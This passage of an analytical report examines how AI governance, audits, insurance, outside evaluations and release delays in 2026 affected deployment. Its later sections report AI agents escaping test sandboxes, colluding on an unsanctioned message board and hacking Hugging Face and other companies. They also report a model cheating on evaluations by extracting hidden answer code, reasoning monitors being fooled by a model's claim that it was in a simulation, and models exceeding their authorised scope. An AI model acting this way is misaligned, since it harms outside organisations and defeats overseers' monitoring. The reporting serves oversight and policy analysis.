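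These gaps are too large to be due to chance alone, even with only 92 people in the smaller group. But McKinsey selected that group for its profits from AI and found that it had both more safeguards and more agents. It did not compare organisations with strong and weak governance to see which deployed more. The high performers also spend more on AI, have more committed leaders and are more likely to have redesigned their work around the technology. Any of these could explain the wider use of agents.

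Heavy use of agents could also lead organisations to adopt governance. An organisation with a thousand agents will probably have had a few alarming incidents and hired someone to deal with them, whereas one with no agents has no unauthorised actions by agents to prevent. Costs follow a similar pattern. High performers are about three times as likely as others to say that costs have limited their use of coding agents, presumably because their heavy use raises their costs.

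Size could produce the same correlation even if governance had no effect. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of the 595 respondents at large organisations reported scaling AI agents, compared with 22% of the 1,035 at smaller ones. Suppose that 80% of the large organisations and 20% of the smaller ones had a formal programme for managing AI risk, and that these programmes made no difference to deployment. In a survey that ignored size, about 35% of organisations with a programme would still be scaling agents, compared with 24% of those without one.

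Adjusting for size would not solve the whole problem. Allen notes that the link between size and adoption also depends on other factors, such as a firm's age, since young firms tend to be small but use AI actively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census researchers, has a similar difficulty. It finds that firms that use AI more broadly also perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms can afford to experiment more.

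Following the same organisations over time would give a better test. If governance leads to deployment, organisations that had strong controls but few agents in 2025 should have added more agents by 2026 than similar organisations with weak controls. McKinsey may already have some of the data needed, because 552 people answered its survey in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues used these respondents' answers to check the findings on jobs, and the results matched those of the full sample. A similar analysis of risk controls and agents would still not account for some differences between organisations, but it could show which usually came first.

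### What buyers could require

Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments include frontier AI audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also recommended that government buyers require frontier AI companies to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These are proposals, so they do not show how many contracts already contain such terms.

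How an audit requirement affects speed would depend on when the developer arranges the audit. Waiting until a hospital asks for one could delay the purchase by weeks or months, while a developer that already has an audit could sell at once. But if the hospital's purchasing process takes six months anyway, starting the audit on the day of the bid might cause no delay.

The requirement would also be harder on small developers. Even the lowest level of audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would take up 15% to 30% of a developer's income from a single $2 million contract, compared with 0.15% to 0.3% of the income from 100 such contracts. A purchasing rule could therefore help large developers sell to cautious agencies while keeping smaller ones out.

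An audit can also go out of date when the developer releases a new version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Suppose a government agency signs a three-year contract for an audited model, and the developer releases a new version every four months. If the contract requires an audit only at the start, the agency will soon be using an unaudited version. If it requires an audit of every version and each audit takes two months, the agency will get each version two months after other customers, unless the auditors can start before release.

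None of the survey results above identifies a purchase that went ahead because of an audit. Good evidence would be a case where a buyer turned a product down, then bought it at the same price after an audit. Sales that follow a government requirement would be weaker evidence, because the buyer might have bought the product sooner without the rule. Such sales would show that an audit can satisfy the rule, but not that it won the buyer's trust.

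### What insurers could require

Insurers can slow adoption by excluding AI from a policy, which leaves the customer to bear any loss that AI causes. They can also speed it by covering those losses on condition that the system passes tests against a standard. Brundage and colleagues urge national governments to decide quickly, "one way or the other", on insurers' requests about exclusions, which were outstanding when they wrote their paper. Until governments decide, a company may not know whether its existing policy would pay. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from clearer rules and more demand for specialised cover.

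Suppose an AI agent would earn a company $300,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the agent is worth using on average. But if the company has only $10 million, one failure would bankrupt it, and a cautious owner might refuse the risk. An insurer that adds 25% for costs and profit would charge $250,000 a year to take over the risk. The company could then use the agent and keep $50,000 a year. If every insurer excluded AI, the cautious owner would go without the agent, while a less cautious one might use it anyway and leave other people to bear the $10 million the company couldn't cover.

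Now suppose the insurer requires an annual test that costs the company $60,000. If the test and the repairs it prompts cut the chance of a loss to 0.5%, the premium falls to $125,000 and the company keeps $115,000 a year, so the condition makes the agent more attractive. If the test finds nothing useful and the chance stays at 1%, the premium and the test together cost $310,000, and the company drops the agent. In general, the condition encourages adoption when

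m × Δp × L > c

Here L is the loss, Δp is the fall in its annual probability, c is the annual cost of testing, and m is the premium divided by the expected loss (1.25 in this example). The same test can therefore encourage the use of a risky agent but discourage the use of a fairly safe one, because the safer agent has less risk to remove.

All of this assumes that the insurer knows the probability of a loss. Insurers normally estimate it from past claims, but rare losses require a very long record. If n insured companies each use an agent for a year without a serious loss, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the annual probability is below about

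3 / n

An insurer would need 300 loss-free years of use to rule out an annual probability of loss above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. With only 300, it could not tell whether a fair premium for the $20 million risk, before costs and profit, was $200,000 or $20,000. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher figure, so a company with a very safe agent might pay ten times too much or decide not to use the agent.

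The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If 300 companies use agents built on the same model, one flaw could affect them all, so a year without losses gives the insurer much less evidence than 300 independent records would. Developers also replace their models often, and claims from an old version may be of little use in predicting claims from the next.

Insurers are unlikely to have a long enough record for agents yet. DSIT's figures imply that only about 1% of UK firms used them in spring 2025, and much of the growth in use at the large organisations McKinsey surveyed came in the following year. Older kinds of AI, such as software that flags suspicious card payments, have a longer history, but they don't take the same actions or fail in the same ways.

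Testing could partly make up for the missing claims data. It can reveal flaws before they cause losses, and insurers could refuse to cover products that fail badly. But to set an accurate premium, an insurer would also need to know how often systems with a given test result go on to cause losses, which again requires claims data. A sandbox makes part of the calculation easier because it limits the size of the loss. If an agent can reach only records worth $2 million, the fair premium differs by $18,000 depending on whether the annual probability of loss is 0.1% or 1%, compared with $180,000 for the $20 million risk.

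## Release records: how long evaluation took and which models it held back

Outside testers typically get a few weeks with a frontier model before its release. As far as the public record shows, the longer delays of 2026 came from developers' own tests and from safeguards that were not ready.

### How much time outside testers get

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked eight developers against the European Union's code of practice for AI. The code requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate time. One indicator is the longest continuous period of access that any outside evaluator had to a model before release. The companies supplied most of the answers.

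| Developer and model | Longest continuous outside access | Did outside tests finish before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated |

The institute lists no outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

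Each figure is a maximum for a single evaluator, so most evaluators probably had less time, though several working one after another could take longer in total. More time does not necessarily mean a better test, because two weeks with no cap on requests might reveal more than five weeks with a tight one. Google DeepMind capped how many requests its evaluators could send, and xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators.

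The access periods do not seem to have grown much since. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on September 22, 2026. METR used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It called its evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment or its compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds. A second outside organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

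Some tests give no clear answer however long they last. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

### Whether releases had to wait

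The length of a test only limits the delay it can cause. Let T be the length of the outside test, S the time the developer needs for other launch work while the test runs, and R the time for any repairs that the test prompts and that hold up the launch. The delay is then

D = max(0, T − S) + R

If the test of GPT-5 took three weeks, the top of OpenAI's range, and other launch work took two, the test delayed the release by one week plus the time spent on repairs. If the other work took three weeks or more, only repairs could have delayed the release. No developer has published how long other launch work or repairs took for a frontier model, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

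There are signs that S was often large. OpenAI gives outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during training), so they can start while its own engineers are still working on the model. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's employees were widely using the model, so they did not delay internal use. At xAI and Z.ai, the tests came before wide internal use and could have delayed it.

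However, Apollo Research says that until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the developer has little other work left, so S is small and the test is more likely to delay release. But a two-week test like METR's for Opus 5.5 would delay release by at most two weeks, plus the time needed for repairs. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1, so the test is unlikely to have held it up for long.

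The deeper outside reviews have not delayed any releases so far because they came out after the models were in use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published its review of that report on March 12. On May 8, METR published its review of another Anthropic risk report from February and found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff with coarse questions.

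A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, 16 weeks after July 15, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

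These reviews did not delay Anthropic's releases because METR had no power to stop them. If Anthropic had needed METR's agreement before releasing anything, the reviews might have delayed it by months. In a later post on his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that the major developers would be insane not to have third parties test their models by now, but worries that the tests aren't binding. The record so far gives him some support. It shows that developers can release models quickly while undergoing outside review, but not that review would be equally quick if reviewers could block a release.

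### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

The table lists cases from 2026 in which a developer changed the timing or scope of a release for safety reasons. It includes Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Model | What prompted the decision | Who decided | Length of delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The damage the model could do | Anthropic | No general release | Fable 5, about two months later |
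| Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | A biology classifier that was not yet precise | Anthropic | None, because the company blocked most biology queries instead | Wider access for biology questions in August |
| GPT-6 Astra (August) | Possible critical ability in hacking | OpenAI | Some internal work paused; effect on the launch unknown | Rollout from September 3 without the strongest cyber functions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22) | Strong hacking ability | Anthropic | None known | Most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model |
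| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Results of internal tests | OpenAI | Open-ended | No October release |
| New Anthropic frontier models (announced November 30) | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Anthropic | Open-ended | Existing models stay available |
| One frontier model inside Anthropic (announced November 30) | Unfinished testing, monitoring and controls | Anthropic | Not stated | Limited use by staff |
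| Anthropic's next model (announced November 30) | Security and alignment work | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Pretraining in January at the earliest |

Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model. Fable 5 followed two months later, but it is a separate model, so the gap only roughly measures how long the public waited for something comparable. Leaving aside the government restrictions that later interrupted its availability, Fable 5's release suggests that safeguards can replace an outright refusal to release, though biologists were the main exception at first.

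OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

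The controls may have delayed the rollout by less than the 27 days that separated it from the warning. OpenAI may have planned to launch in September all along, and the pause applied only to work that fell short of the new controls, so other preparations could continue. The effect on access is clearer, since security professionals could use Astra's full hacking ability in September only if they were among a small group of testers.

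Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not find a restricted version that it was willing to sell. It could still release the model later, although the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* makes the decision sound final. Filters that block dangerous questions do little to keep an agent within its scope, because it can exceed its authority during an ordinary task. OpenAI already had sandboxes and automated monitoring for its coding agents, but evidently did not think they made the model safe enough for the public. This case therefore counts against the idea that containment lets a developer release a model whose behaviour it does not trust.

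### Three separate delays at Anthropic

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three delays in one essay, and some news reports treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his account of two of them. The company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, delaying some launches. It had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. The quoted passage gives no length for either delay.

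The third delay affects a future model. Anthropic moved the start of its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

Johnson's article combines all three, reporting that Anthropic is delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also begins by saying that the company has postponed the release of its next generation of models until January, but later explains that the date refers to pretraining. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the pause in releases from the training delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next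 frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that customers can still use all of the company's current models.

Each delay has a different effect. The pause in general releases keeps finished or nearly finished models from customers now, and it will last until the classifiers are good enough. The limit on internal use restricts how much freedom Anthropic's staff give a model and may slow their research, but customers would not notice it directly. The pretraining delay will not affect customers until much later, because a model needs further training and testing after pretraining. It could push back the eventual release by six weeks, or by less if the extra preparation prevents later problems.

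Most of Anthropic's six weeks is repair time, R, and little of it is testing time, T. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) harder to steal.

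Scripps News describes a fourth measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones. How much this delays development depends on how much researchers rely on the latest model to build the next. If they could not start on a new model without its help, the wait would add 14 days to every generation. If they can keep working with the previous model, they lose only two weeks of the new model's extra help.

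Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. He puts their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay is between about 12% and 23% of that lead, if Chinese developers do not slow down too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. A single day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a newly listed share, but the rise does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

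### What caused the delays

No public account of these delays says that an outside evaluator caused one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic itself had found its classifiers inadequate. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that the results of external testing were consistent with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research.

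Outside evaluators may still have had more influence than the record shows. Developers can redact or edit much of what evaluators write, and an evaluator who privately persuades a company to fix something may never get public credit. For example, after the outside review of its methods for gpt-oss, OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting others, but did not say whether the changes affected the release date.

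Both sides of the dispute can also claim the November pause as evidence, depending on whether they treat Anthropic's safety standard as optional or fixed. Suppose the classifiers need another eight weeks of work. If Anthropic would otherwise have released its models at once, the standard delays deployment by eight weeks. But if Anthropic would never release them without adequate classifiers, finishing that work three weeks early speeds up deployment by three weeks.

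For the most dangerous models at Anthropic and OpenAI, a fixed safety standard seems the more realistic assumption. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when both had strong commercial reasons to release them. If the standard is fixed, better classifiers, monitoring and controls would bring the release date forward, since developers are waiting for these safeguards. The assumption is weaker for companies that have not shown the same restraint, and it could stop being true of Anthropic and OpenAI if a rival took a large lead.

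Anthropic limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, so here too, stronger monitoring at the outset might have allowed full internal deployment sooner. This supports the view that monitoring is part of the infrastructure for deployment, although the evidence is the company's own explanation of its decision.

### Whether safeguards opened access later

Safeguards have widened access to some models after release, but more slowly for cybersecurity than for ordinary biology questions. Opus 5.5 was available on all of Anthropic's platforms and three large cloud services from September 22, but it sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

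Organisations whose biological research is hindered by Anthropic's filters can apply to its life sciences verification programme. The company also plans to expand a similar programme that would give cybersecurity professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. Checking who users are can partly replace judging the intent of their requests, because a question about a software flaw may look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or an attacker. But applications take time, and small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are.

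Anthropic says in its system card that the wide safety margin for cybersecurity is temporary while it works to reduce false alarms. OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra's cyber functions through a programme called Daybreak. These are plans, so they are weaker evidence than the change to Fable 5's biology rules, which customers could use straight away. If the companies carry out these plans, safeguards will have allowed an early release to most people and a later one to specialists.

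### What rivals did meanwhile

Other developers continued to announce and release models while OpenAI held its own back. Between OpenAI's warning about Astra on August 7 and the rollout on September 3, xAI released Grok 4.6 and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* and *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*. Two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though access was still restricted when 9to5Google published *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

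These releases do not show that OpenAI lost customers because of the delays. Its rivals had probably planned their launches long before and would have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra on the market in October, so the missing product was an upgrade. But the examples do confirm the race argument's assumption that a company acting alone loses time relative to its competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good practice. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a voluntary safeguard becomes less of a disadvantage to the first company over time, because rivals adopt it too. OpenAI's promise in September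 to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account. Matching a long pause in releases would be a harder test, because a pause is a far greater burden than giving a few outsiders desks and laptops.

### What embedded evaluators have done so far

The earliest of these projects, METR and Redwood Research's attempt to beat OpenAI's agent monitoring, took three weeks, from July 21 to August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, on October 22.

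OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The company kept expanding the monitoring system during the review, so the three weeks do not seem to have stopped its own work. In the pilot, an outside check improved a safeguard without any visible delay to a release. Outsiders can learn little about the benefit, however, because the public has only a summary and OpenAI's claim that the repairs work.

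In a longer investigation, METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this work began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it. The investigation is therefore not strictly a result of that scheme, though it shows what evaluators can do with deep access.

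METR concluded that the pace of development had about doubled in a year. It combined benchmark scores into an index and compared the index's growth rate before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

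Other evidence in the investigation was weaker. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate and applied to all the work that matters, progress should have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or other steps, such as waiting for experiments, may limit the pace. METR had warned in its May review that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate.

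Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and to list important evidence it could not discuss. It could not do this independently after the pilot at OpenAI.

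At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in about 11 weeks at the pace before October 2025, or 9 to 17 weeks across METR's confidence interval. A test of fixed length therefore holds back more improvement than it did a year earlier, and its results go out of date sooner. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, shortly before or during METR's investigation, so an evaluator who spends 11 weeks on one model may finish after the company has already started using its successor internally.

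Faster progress also leaves less time to find problems, which is an argument for checking models more often. Embedded evaluators might reconcile the two by examining each model during training, so that most of their results are ready before the release decision. In the formula, this would increase S without shortening the test.

There is not yet enough experience to tell whether embedding outside evaluators in AI companies works. METR's team began work inside Anthropic in October, and by November 30 the company had added SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research began a pilot on a similar scale at OpenAI in November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work there for four months and assess models throughout training, testing and internal use.

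The pilot should end around March 2027, and Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish material that rests on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. This adds a step each time, so limits that protect OpenAI's secrets may also slow the evaluation.

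Staffing is another constraint. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said a team of this size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic. He argued that a model going rogue is a business risk, which companies overlook when they think oversight slows them down. Both men work for security firms that could benefit from more outside testing, but Krell's objection is easier to check. If Anthropic keeps six METR evaluators as its number of models grows, they will have to leave more models unexamined or take longer over each one.

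## Reports on the 2026 test escapes and the pauses that followed

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped parts of their training or testing for days or weeks. These pauses are the best real-world test so far of the argument that a safeguard can save time by preventing a longer stop later. Poor containment clearly delayed work at both companies, but it is much harder to establish how much time a better sandbox would have saved.

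### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it can decide which safeguards they need. It runs these tests in sandboxes and switches off some of the usual safeguards to see what a model could do without them. In July, agents in one such test got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Most of the activity involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

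In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and spent two days on repairs. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

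Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI writes more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In either version, the June alert came two weeks before the attack. The monitoring tool worked that day, and people decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on site over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as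 intended, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed the scorer would check their method as well as their answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Better test questions might therefore have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Dropping all 198 would have taken little effort, but some may just have been very hard, and testing a model's limits requires hard questions.

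METR's review independently confirms much of what the agents did, but not that OpenAI needed to stop work for as long as it did. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

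### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as severe. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions for each test stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

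The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In his letter, Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic largely concedes the point about monitoring. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Less is public about the other two developers. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse model had hacked another company, and blamed a configuration mistake during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. Google disclosed on September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. KTVU mentions no halt at either company, but its list of incidents is brief, so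 this is weak evidence that neither was delayed. The length of any halt also depends partly on how a company chooses to respond to a failure.

### How long the halts lasted

The main halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped.

| Company | What stopped | Length | What followed |
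|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28, or at most about 39 days after July 20 | The run restarted |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from September 20 | Work resumed on October 1 |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | At most 39 days, if the halt began no earlier than July 23 | Tests had resumed by August 31 |
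| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by August 31 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the value of the delayed training.

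OpenAI's September pause was shorter than the hold on its largest run but covered more of its work. The pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. If the two-week pause and the September pause stopped the same work, that work was paused for 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, about a third of the time.

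Customers kept the models they already had. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products in July, and Fortune notes that smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued during the first pause. The halts mostly delayed future models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but does not say for how long. The large run that restarted on August 28 was for later versions of Astra, so pausing it probably had little effect on the launch six days later.

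Anthropic's halts are harder to date because the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives no start date for the halt in outside hacking tests and describes the halt in internal tests only as brief. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after publishing this account. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have come out earlier without the halts.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to the same account. The move began in April, before the July disclosures, so it counts as prevention rather than a response to the incidents. Product teams also stopped developing most new features, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer. If each engineer was away for two to three months, Anthropic gave up between 25 and 38 person-years of product work. It strengthened its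 own systems but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the failures occurred.

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not need one if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. The contrast narrowed two weeks later, when Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped part of its training. A count of halts based on announcements up to mid-August would have missed Anthropic's.

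### The new monitoring and what it costs

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training and test run that involved tools. It now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement has covered all tool use by Astra since August 7.

The system works in stages, like Anthropic's two-stage misuse classifiers, but it examines the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The June 27 run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it, whereas under the new rule uncertainty about such an alert would be a reason to pause.

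OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Anthropic reported an overhead of roughly 1% for its newer misuse classifiers, which do a narrower job. If a developer had a fixed supply of computing and used all of it for monitored activity, a 20% overhead would reduce the work it could do by a sixth (1 − 1/1.2), or nearly nine weeks of work over a year. If only half of the computing went to monitored activity, the loss would be a little under five weeks.

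OpenAI's two pauses totaled about three and a half weeks. On this rough calculation, permanent monitoring could delay work more than the pauses did, even if it prevented both. The comparison makes monitoring look worse than it is, because a developer can buy more computing to offset the overhead, while a pause in training delays work however many chips the developer owns. It also leaves out the hold on the largest run and the harm to Hugging Face. Still, a developer that cared only about its own speed might not find monitoring worthwhile.

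Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has put a modified version into its higher-risk RL environments and also reviews more of its staff's use of agents after the fact. It has not published a cost for the new monitoring.

Anthropic also checked whether monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The misuse classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case, which involved Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A company that relied only on such monitors could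 have paid for them and still faced the halt.

Some of the new monitoring also affects customers. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in its public products and automatically stops activity that might be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through OpenAI's API just stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

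In a November statement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI said it also intended to have an outside evaluator, METR, look for misbehaviour in its largest RL run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.

### Whether earlier safeguards would have saved time

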